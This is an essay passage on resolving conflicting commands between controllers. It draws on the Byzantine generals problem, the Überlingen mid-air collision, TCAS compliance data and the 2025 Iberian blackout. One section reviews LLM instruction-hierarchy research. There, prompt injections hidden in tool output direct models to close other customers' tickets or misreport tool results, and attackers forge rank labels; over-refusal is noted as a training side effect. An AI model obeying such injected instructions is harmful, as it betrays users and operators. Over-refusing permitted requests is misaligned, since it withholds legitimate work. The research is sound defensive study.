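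Agachan and colleagues recommend letting a manager order revisions only when it can verify a fault, such as a false claim. Their experiment didn't show that such orders help. The easily verified part of the task was the laptops' specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports got these entirely right, so a manager had almost nothing to fix there. The recommendation still makes sense, because a writer that obeys nearly every order to revise needs a manager whose objections are usually right.

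### Override by design

Some engineers fix in advance the point at which a second controller takes over, instead of leaving the decision to the component. *Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* (2017), University of Illinois lecture slides based on slides by the computer scientist Lui Sha, presents a design of this kind called Simplex. A complex controller that performs well but may contain errors runs the system until switching logic detects trouble. A simple controller that engineers can verify then takes over.

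The slides introduce the idea with a programmer, Joe, who has to write a program that sorts a list. He knows a slow method well, and he has a 50% chance of getting a fast one right. A correct program earns an A if it is fast and a B if it is slow, and an incorrect program earns an F. Joe's program can run the fast method, check whether the result is in order, and use the slow method if it isn't. As long as the check is reliable, he never gets an F.

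Checking the order of the list is not enough, because the fast method might also take over the processor, damage the list that the slow method needs, or never finish. Joe therefore needs a time limit, a protected copy of the list, and a restriction that lets the fast method rearrange items but not change them. The general rule in the slides is that a critical component may use a less reliable one but must not depend on it.

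A simple backup can help much more than extra copies. A component that lasts ten years on average has a 22% chance of still working after 15 years. Three copies with a majority vote have only a 13% chance, because at least two of them have probably failed by then. One copy with a backup a tenth as complex, which the slides assume fails a tenth as often, has an 89% chance. This assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch to the backup always works. If the switch caught only 90% of failures, the chance would drop to about 82%.

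A switch can act too late or act unnecessarily. Suppose a self-driving test car approaches a barrier at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller only brakes. On a dry road, the car slows by 5 metres per second every second and needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the boundary for switching to the simple controller must be at least 42 metres from the barrier.

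On a wet road the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The switch still acts at 42 metres, and the car hits the barrier at about 30 kilometres per hour. The simple controller worked as designed, but it took over too late to stop the car before the barrier.

Moving the boundary to 60 metres prevents this crash. But if the complex controller normally starts a smooth stop at 55 metres, the switch will now interrupt it on every approach, including those that would have ended safely. A boundary that changed with the weather would avoid most of these interruptions, but it would need a sensor for wet roads, and a fault in that sensor could make the switch happen too late again. The simple part of the system is trustworthy largely because it is simple, so every refinement of the boundary removes some of the reason to trust it.

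The best boundary depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the boundary should move outwards as long as each extra metre prevents at least one crash for every thousand needless stops it adds. Designers tend to underestimate the harm from needless switching if they assume that the fallback is harmless. In the AWS outage of 2025, the fallback caused harm.

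Some systems have no single limit that suits everyone. The slides give students the problem of making a push-button morphine pump safe for a patient, when an overdose could be fatal. A simple program could count recent doses and refuse any above a fixed limit. But a limit that protects a frail patient may leave a larger one in pain, and the button presses alone don't show whether the patient needs more morphine or has already had too much.

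## When two controllers give conflicting commands

The Simplex design has two controllers, but its switching logic puts only one in charge at a time. Many components have no such switch. They can receive two commands that can't both be right, and they may have no way to determine which controller is at fault, or whether a third party has misreported one of the commands.

### The Byzantine generals

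Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), turned this uncertainty into the puzzle that gave Byzantine faults their name. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One is the commander and the others are his lieutenants, but any of them may be a traitor. The loyal generals need a procedure that guarantees two things:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
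- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

"Loyal" here means only that a general follows the procedure. Neither condition requires the order to be good, so if a loyal commander gives a mistaken order, every loyal lieutenant will carry it out.

Suppose there are three generals and at most one traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

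- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying. The second condition then requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.
- The commander is a traitor who sent the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" has to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one and refer them to a rigorous proof. They also show that even approximate agreement is impossible, since three generals can't guarantee to attack within ten minutes of each other.

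Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could each play the parts of up to m members of that group and so solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

A commander and three lieutenants can still coordinate if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. A lieutenant who receives no order treats that as an order to retreat. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant has at least two orders to attack, whatever the traitor claims. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

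This takes nine messages, while the full procedure for seven generals, two of them traitors, takes 156. The procedure assumes that every message arrives intact, and that the receiver knows who sent it and can tell if a message is missing.

If the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors. With three generals, a lying Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat" order, because he can't forge the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, see that he is the traitor, and both retreat by default.

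### The collision over Überlingen

Real controllers can give conflicting commands even when none of them is a traitor. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. It first warns the crew of traffic and then, if a collision looks likely, issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on two approaching aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

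On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
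| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | No instruction from the ground | Air traffic controller begins an order to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew begins one about two seconds later | Crew begins to descend as TCAS commands a climb |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | Air traffic controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it |
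| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands a faster descent | Descending |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS commands a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people. Either controller alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the Boeing. If both had followed the air traffic controller, who had not told the Boeing to move, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft would also have separated if the Tupolev had climbed and the Boeing had stayed level.

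The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. A copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the captain replied that the air traffic controller was "guiding us down". The copilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official role on that flight and nobody took up his point. The airline's operations manual also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found faults in the international rules on TCAS as well, which were incomplete and partly contradictory.

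Neither controller received information about the other's command. TCAS does not receive radio instructions, and no automatic link sent its commands to the air traffic controller. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after the advisory, but the air traffic controller said he did not notice the message, which partly overlapped another aircraft's call. He was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his screen.

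In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if air traffic control gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. In 2004, it recommended an exception for when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, but even then pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A crew that is advised to climb but can't do so safely may therefore stay level, but should not descend. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, now has a similar rule. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, paraphrases it as requiring crews to follow the advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

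The rule has not prevented every repeat. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to Squawk7777's (2013) summary of the Swiss investigation, posted on a pilots' forum, one crew began to follow its TCAS advisories and then switched to the air traffic controller's instructions.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

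Eurocontrol's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS Mode Selection and Serviceability* (2021) used radar recordings from the core of European airspace to check how crews respond to TCAS advisories. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, gives the main results in its notice *TCAS Needs Your Help!*. Over 12 months, crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly, and in 34% they moved in the opposite direction.

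For plain "climb" and "descend" commands, FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30%. About half of the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, and up to 22% went the wrong way. Compliance with these commands was lower than the overall 34%, probably because the overall figure includes other types of advisory. Airbus, also citing Eurocontrol, says that crews fail to follow more than 40% of advisories correctly, whereas the federation's figure implies 62%. When compliance was measured may explain some of this gap, because compliance with some types of advisory improved when they lasted at least 12 seconds.

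An earlier Eurocontrol study, described by Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The two studies may have judged responses differently, so their results don't show that pilots have got worse. The choice of measure can make a large difference. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

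These figures don't translate directly into collision risk. Eurocontrol says its study is "not well placed" to determine whether incorrect responses reduce safety. It does consider opposite reactions the most critical, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height. One crew obeys a command to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS has commanded the other crew to climb at the same rate. The vertical gap after 25 seconds depends on what the other crew does.

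| Other crew's response | Vertical gap after 25 seconds |
|---|---|
| Climbs at the full rate | 1,250 feet |
| Climbs at half the rate | about 940 feet |
| Stays level | 625 feet |
| Descends at half the rate | about 310 feet |
| Descends at the full rate | 0 feet |

A weak response still leaves most of the gap, ignoring the command leaves half, and only a full descent leaves none. A compliance rate that counts all incorrect responses together can therefore hide large differences in danger. The gap also depends on both crews. If each complied 38% of the time, independently of the other, both would comply in only about 14% of encounters.

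*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the radar study did not examine why crews failed to comply. Some may have had a good reason, such as terrain, but it seems unlikely that a third of crews did. Inadequate training is one plausible cause. In *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots who had been involved in an event where a crew did not follow TCAS reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Pritchett and Fleming found that training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

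Automation can take the choice away from the crew. An Airbus function helps the crew follow the advisory through the autopilot. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude.

### Which instruction a language model follows

LLMs also receive commands from several controllers. A shop that builds a customer-service assistant writes a system message that sets the rules for every conversation, and customers then type their own requests. The model may also read web pages, emails and the output of other agents, any of which can contain instructions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants an instruction in such text.

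In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues compared the situation to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that models should instead rank the sources of their instructions and defer to the higher-ranked one when instructions conflict. The usual order is the system message, then the user, then tool output. This resembles the rule for TCAS, but it ranks sources by how much the designer trusts them. If the system message contains a mistake, a model that follows the ranking perfectly will carry it out, like any component that obeys a single wrong controller.

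*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 with simple conflicts, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed only the higher-ranked one in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the model. Their output often reflected their default tendencies instead. For example, when one source asked for lowercase and the other for capitals, all six tended to use lowercase, whichever source asked for it.

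The models followed a ranking much more often when the prompt spelled it out. When the user's message labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and explained which should take priority, the six models followed the right one 52% to 81% of the time. So a large part of the failure came from the models giving little weight to the system message as such.

Newer models handle conflicting commands better on average, but they vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, some between the system message and the user, and others between the user and an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

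| Model | Kept to system message over user | Kept to user over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The table shows that a model can be reliable with one pair of controllers and unreliable with another. These figures can't show how much models have improved since the 2025 study, because the tests differ. In many of McCauley and colleagues' cases, a model could pass by refusing, which is easier than writing an answer of the right length.

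Resistance also depends on the type of command. On average, the models resisted 94.0% of hidden instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4% of hidden instructions to misreport what a tool had returned. This could be a serious weakness for a subagent, whose main job is often to report what it finds. Explicit warnings helped some models but not others. With a detailed warning about hidden instructions, Grok 4.20's score on tool output rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3's stayed at about 5%.

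*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some models reverse or ignore the ranking rather than just apply it weakly. Of the eight models tested, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some gave neither priority. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity indicated which command it would follow. The researchers altered that activity and raised the model's compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. They did this in only one model, with four conflicts about format and style, so the result may not apply to conflicts about safety.

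All these tests use two ranks, but a subagent may receive instructions from a developer, an orchestrator, several other agents and a set of project files. A ranking based on message type can't place one agent above another if their messages arrive in the same form. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each instruction a numbered rank, with up to 12 ranks in a task. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

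The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model fails the whole task if it breaks any instruction that should have won. On a coding task with six such instructions, a model that got each one right 87% of the time would pass only about 43% of tasks, even if all its code worked. But the conflicts themselves also made the tasks harder, apart from the difficulty of following many instructions at once. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of ranks and conflicts but kept the number of winning instructions fixed, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points between the easiest and hardest versions.

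The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. Changing the rank numbers slightly, while keeping their order, changed GPT-5.4's pass-or-fail result on 16.4% of coding tasks. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The conflicts were all written into a single message, so the test doesn't show how models behave when live agents argue with them.

Training can make a model better at following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between sources, including attacks generated during the training. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They note that a model can also learn to refuse too much, which preserves the ranking but makes the model less useful. A test therefore needs to include requests that the model should carry out, as well as check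 that it follows the higher-ranked instruction.

### Ranking, voting and asking

A fixed order of precedence is the fastest remedy, because a component can apply it without contacting anyone. But every component has to use the same order. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's manual put air traffic control first while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so the aircraft collided even though each had a clear priority. A fixed order also fails when the top-ranked controller is wrong, unless the rule has an exception like the one for terrain.

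A component also has to identify who sent each command. A rank label is useful only if a lower-ranked source can't forge it, and signatures prevent such forgery for the generals. LLMs, however, receive labels and commands in the same text. Some attacks in McCauley and colleagues' tests imitate the formatting that separates a tool's output from the rest of the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could give a malicious instruction a high rank. The software around the model can assign ranks and remove imitations, but the model still has to follow the ranks.

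Voting doesn't require anyone to know in advance which controller is best, but it does need enough voters, time to exchange messages, and a default for ties. Two controllers who disagree have one vote each, so voting could not have helped the Tupolev's crew. Voters also have to fail independently. Four agents are enough to tolerate one traitor, but if all four run on the same model and read the same malicious web page, they may all follow its instructions, becoming four traitors who vote for the same wrong command.

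Asking a controller to resolve the conflict works best when it comes from a misunderstanding that one of the controllers can clear up. The component also needs a safe state to wait in and a controller who is available and better informed than it is. The Tupolev's crew had about 35 seconds between the TCAS command to climb and the collision. The air traffic controller's first order had taken nearly eight seconds to transmit, and he repeated it without knowing about the TCAS command, so he might well have given the same order if the crew had asked.

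LLM agents usually have more time to raise a conflict, but the models in *Control Illusion* mentioned it or asked about it in only 0.1% to 20.3% of cases. Mentioning it did not always help. Llama-70B did so most often, but then followed the lower-ranked instruction more often than the higher-ranked one. It can also be unclear whom to ask. When a system message conflicts with a customer's request, the developer who wrote the message is rarely present, and asking the customer which instruction to follow would let the lower-ranked controller decide.

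## When commands are only partly carried out

Even when controllers agree, a command takes effect only as far as the components carry it out. The shortfall is often proportionate. If a grid operator asks ten power plants to cut output by 10 megawatts (MW) each and nine of them do, output falls by 90 MW instead of 100. Other commands work only if every component carries them out, and partial compliance can leave the system worse off than if no component had complied.

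### Ten ships and one radio channel

Suppose ten ships have orders to change to a new radio channel at noon, and each switches with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average 9.5 ships switch, but the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About 32% of the time exactly one ship stays on the old channel, and about 9% of the time two or more do.

How much this matters depends on what a split does to the fleet. Say the new channel is worth 10 if every ship is on it and the old one is worth 6, but a split fleet is worth nothing because some ship will miss a warning. If each ship switches with probability p, the average value of giving the order is

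10p¹⁰ + 6(1−p)¹⁰

| Chance that each ship switches | Chance that all ten switch | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 60% | 6.0 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 |

At 95% compliance the admiral's order makes almost no difference, and at 90% it does harm. Nearly all the benefit comes from the last few percentage points. Larger fleets need even higher compliance, because if each of twenty ships has a 95% chance of switching, they all switch only 36% of the time. But if one ship on the wrong channel did little harm, 95% compliance would be almost as good as 100%.

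The calculation also assumes that ships fail independently. If the order goes out in one broadcast that either all the ships hear or all of them miss, the fleet never splits, and the same 95% gives an average of 9.8. Shared failures therefore help here, although they are dangerous in a vote.

Programmers often deal with this problem with two-phase commit, in which a coordinator asks every machine whether it is ready and gives the final command only if all of them confirm. If the ships that were not going to switch fail to confirm, either every ship switches or none does, and the average value rises from 6.0 to 8.4. The procedure doesn't help if a ship confirms and then fails to switch. If the flagship stops communicating after collecting the confirmations, the other ships can't tell whether to switch.

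### The theory of second best

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) considers an economy that reaches its best state only if several conditions hold at once. It shows that if one condition can't hold, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy, and a state that meets more of the conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

A boat with two engines shows why. Let x and y be the thrust of each engine, from 0 to 1. The captain wants full speed in a straight line, and turning is costly, so her loss is

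4(x − y)² + (1 − x)² + (1 − y)²

With both engines at full thrust, the loss is zero. If the second engine is dead (y = 0) and the first stays at full thrust as originally commanded, the boat goes in circles and the loss is 5. That is worse than shutting the first engine down too, which gives a loss of 2. The best setting for the first engine is a thrust of 0.2, which gives a loss of 1.8.

The theorem means we can't assume that more compliance is always better. It doesn't imply that partial compliance is usually worse than none, or show which way the other components should adjust. It also matters only when components affect each other. Without the turning term, full thrust would be best for the first engine whatever the second did. The captain can find the second-best setting only if she knows that an engine is dead.

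### How a grid controls its voltage

Partial compliance contributed to the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The controller was Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish transmission grid, and the main components were power plants. Many of its commands were standing instructions, written into the operating procedures that plants must follow.

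In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store energy and return it many times a second. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). They measure active power, which runs machines and lights, in megawatts (MW). By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. Producing it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded.

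A grid therefore needs equipment that absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises. Conventional plants, with their large spinning generators, can adjust how much they absorb continuously. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, switch on or off in steps. Solar and wind plants connect through electronic inverters, which can also respond to voltage, but the Spanish rules did not require them to do so. Location also matters because voltage is largely a local problem. Bialek notes that the ten conventional plants providing continuous control that day were mainly in the centre and north. Much of the wind and solar generation was in the south-west.

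### From 355 megawatts to a blackout

In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting transmission lines. This worked, but each line then carried less power and absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also switched off some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. As with the boat, improving one condition created another problem because another control was weak.

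The voltage was still within its limits at 12:32. The trade magazine POWER gives the sequence of events that followed, and ENTSO-E gives the size and time of the three main losses.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
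| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The three losses total 2,010 MW. Many accounts give 2.5 GW, apparently because they include the earlier 500 MW reduction.

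That reduction mattered because the plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the effect in *The Iberian Blackout*. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2 MVAr, for each MW it produces. A cut of 500 MW therefore removed about 100 MVAr of absorption in under a minute, just as the grid needed more. The plants had followed a rule that did not take voltage into account.

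When a plant disconnects, it immediately stops absorbing reactive power. Just before the trip near Granada, the generation behind the transformer was absorbing 165 MVAr. Losing that absorption raised the voltage at other plants, some of which then disconnected and raised it further. Small rooftop solar systems were also disconnecting, so their owners drew more from the grid and the imbalance grew.

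The disconnections came from protective relays, devices that cut off equipment when the voltage gets too high. Tripping is a relay's fallback action, and it may be sensible for the equipment behind the relay. But when the transformer tripped, the main grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts (kV), below the Spanish upper limit of 435 kV. Albustami and Taha point out that many relays measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the main grid is within its limits. The panel also found relays with wrong settings, such as trip levels below the legal limits or no time delay to let a brief spike pass.

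*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) used simulated grids to test how much extra absorption would stop such a cascade. In one grid, a sudden loss of load pushed a plant's relay over its limit. The plant tripped after 0.16 seconds, and nine more followed. When an action absorbed 17 MVAr, all ten plants still tripped, while an action that absorbed 48 MVAr prevented all the trips. The two actions were calculated by different methods, so they differed in more than size. The simulation does show how a partial response can prevent nothing, because a relay that trips too early removes more absorption than the response has added. The grids had deliberately small safety margins, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in real grids.

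Red Eléctrica had more absorption available than it could use in time. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, and a person had to decide to use the rest and then switch it on. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

The last defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short. It carried out its standing command in full, but it was not designed for this kind of failure and made the problem worse. Bialek explains that the disconnected customers stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less load, both of which pushed the voltage up further.

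### Broken rules and inadequate ones

Operating Procedure 7.4 gave conventional plants a standing command to absorb or produce a reference amount of reactive power that depended on the voltage. They had to match this amount at least 75% of the time, and several large plants did not. Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, says compliance was measured in hourly samples and notes that the panel did not establish why plants fell short.

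Some accounts present this share of time as a share of output. pv magazine reported that conventional generators reached less than 75% of the required output at critical moments, and Bialek's slides refer to less than 75% of the required reaction. The two shares can be very different. Suppose the reference is 100 MVAr. A plant passes if it absorbs exactly 100 MVAr in 80% of the samples and nothing in the rest. If the permitted error is less than 10 MVAr, a plant that always absorbs 90 MVAr fails, although it would probably be more useful in an emergency. The result also does not show what a plant was doing at 12:32, because a plant that failed may have been on its reference in that minute and one that passed may not have been.

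Some of the behaviour that contributed to the blackout broke a rule, and some followed an inadequate rule. The table sorts the main items using findings from ENTSO-E and POWER.

| What happened | What the rules asked | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Some conventional plants matched their reference less than 75% of the time | A match at least 75% of the time | Yes, unless the plant had an exemption |
| Some plants disconnected below the voltage limits | Staying connected up to those limits | Yes |
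| Renewable plants absorbed less as the voltage rose | A fixed proportion of output | No |
| Some plants changed output very fast | No limit on speed | No |
| Conventional plants adjusted their absorption slowly | No required speed | No |
| Voltage could approach the level at which plants could legally disconnect | A limit of 435 kV for the grid, and 435 or 440 kV for plants | No |

Penalties might have made conventional plants follow the 75% rule, which they could break without economic consequences. But penalties would not have changed the behavior of renewable plants that were already following their own rule, and perfect compliance with the fixed power factor would still have removed about 100 MVAr in the first 48 seconds. According to POWER, the panel concluded that no single factor would have caused the collapse alone, and its simulations indicated that larger reactive margins could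 have prevented it. Better compliance and better rules might each have supplied some of that margin.

The 75% rule was also weak for a group of plants that has to work together, even though it sounds demanding for a single plant. Suppose ten plants each match their reference 75% of the time, independently, and the grid needs at least eight of them to match at once. It will have enough about 53% of the time, even though every plant complies with the rule. If each plant matched 90% of the time, the grid would have enough about 93% of the time. This example is simplified, since real shortfalls add up more gradually and some plants matter more than others.

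After the blackout, CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator, drew up changes that raise the requirement to 90% of samples and reject any sample missing a real-time measurement. A new service under which more plants could control voltage had been in preparation for years. CNMC records that Red Eléctrica held a public consultation on it from November 2023 to February 2024, after two pilot projects. CNMC's approval, *Resolución por la que se modifican los procedimientos de operación* (2025), is dated 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

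Joan Groizard, Spain's secretary of state for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that the rule took almost five years because some companies opposed it, according to El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026). He also acknowledged that nobody had treated it as very urgent, because nobody imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole country. Following the operator's set points is still voluntary under the new service. A July 2026 notice in BOE (2026), the official gazette, proposes reviewing whether that should change and whether the service's incentives are adequate.

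### The dispute over blame

In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica blames the generators. It argues that plants disconnected when the voltage was still within the permitted range, and that the conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power required of them. It adds that when it scheduled plants for the day, it assumed, as always, that all of them would follow the rules.

The large utilities blame that scheduling. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, president of their association, Aelec, says that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (the conventional, spinning kind). She also says it had failed to correct a known weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings.

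*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, supports part of the utilities' case. EPRI found that the number of voltage-controlling plants scheduled was the lowest recorded in 2025. One plant had become unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. Operators also made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which EPRI thinks may have made it harder for them to track the state of the grid.

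Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the utilities in the dispute, sponsored the review and supplied some of its data. EPRI says its work was independent and does not assign blame. The sponsorship is a reason to be careful with the review's choice of topics, which leans towards the operator's decisions, but not to dismiss its count of plants. Bialek also says that fewer conventional plants than usual were providing voltage control.

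The evidence that the generators underperformed is also not fully independent. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, says that some thermal plants underperformed, perhaps critically, but it cites Red Eléctrica's own report for this. ENTSO-E's panel, which found that some plants had not met the 75% rule, provides better evidence. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, but it also included one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from CNMC, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E also says that the panel's report is not meant to allocate liability.

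The two main accusations are compatible, because each side describes a change that the other could have made. A grid's absorption depends on how many plants are running and how much each delivers. Suppose the grid needs 1,000 MVAr and ten plants could provide 100 each. If they deliver only 75 each, the grid is 250 short. Full delivery by the ten plants would have closed the gap, and so would four more plants delivering 75 each.

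Red Eléctrica's defence also has a gap. The rule let plants miss their reference up to a quarter of the time, so if Red Eléctrica's schedule depended on full delivery at every moment, it needed more than the rule required. The company's statement doesn't make clear whether it did. The utilities can't blame a plant's failure to match its reference on a shortage of plants, unless the shortage pushed their own plants out of range. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has run the grid more cautiously, at a cost it puts at €783 million, and has begun to scale back these precautions.

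CNMC's criticism of the grid operator in October 2026 tells us less about the cause of the failure than the headlines suggest, because its report did not analyse why the grid failed. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that CNMC examined how Red Eléctrica restored the supply. The regulator called the recovery swift and effective, but found that nobody had fully tested the process and that some power stations in the restoration plan were unavailable when needed.

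Separate proceedings deal with possible breaches of the law. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that by December the regulator had worked out the first fines, for infringements it considers minor. Only three cases concern very serious infringements, including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company. CNMC is also judging a dispute that is partly about its own slowness to approve the new voltage rule.

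### Practical drift

People also depart from rules, often for good local reasons. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, analysed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and called the underlying process practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

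The rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters often flew there earlier. Inside the zone, their crews also kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside it. The crew of a radar aircraft was supposed to track everyone, but had come to treat the helicopters as largely someone else's responsibility. Each habit made sense to the people who had it, and the habits did no visible harm for a long time because the groups had so little to do with each other.

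On the day of the accident the groups suddenly depended on each other, and the fighter pilots acted as if everyone else was still following the written rules. To them, an aircraft that was already in the zone and using the wrong code didn't look friendly. As with the split fleet, the helicopters would probably have been safe if every group had followed the written procedure, or if all of them had known and planned for the actual practice. Snook studied a single accident in great depth, so his account explains how drift can kill but not how often it does. Much drift is probably harmless, or even an improvement on the rules.

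### Discretion and work-to-rule

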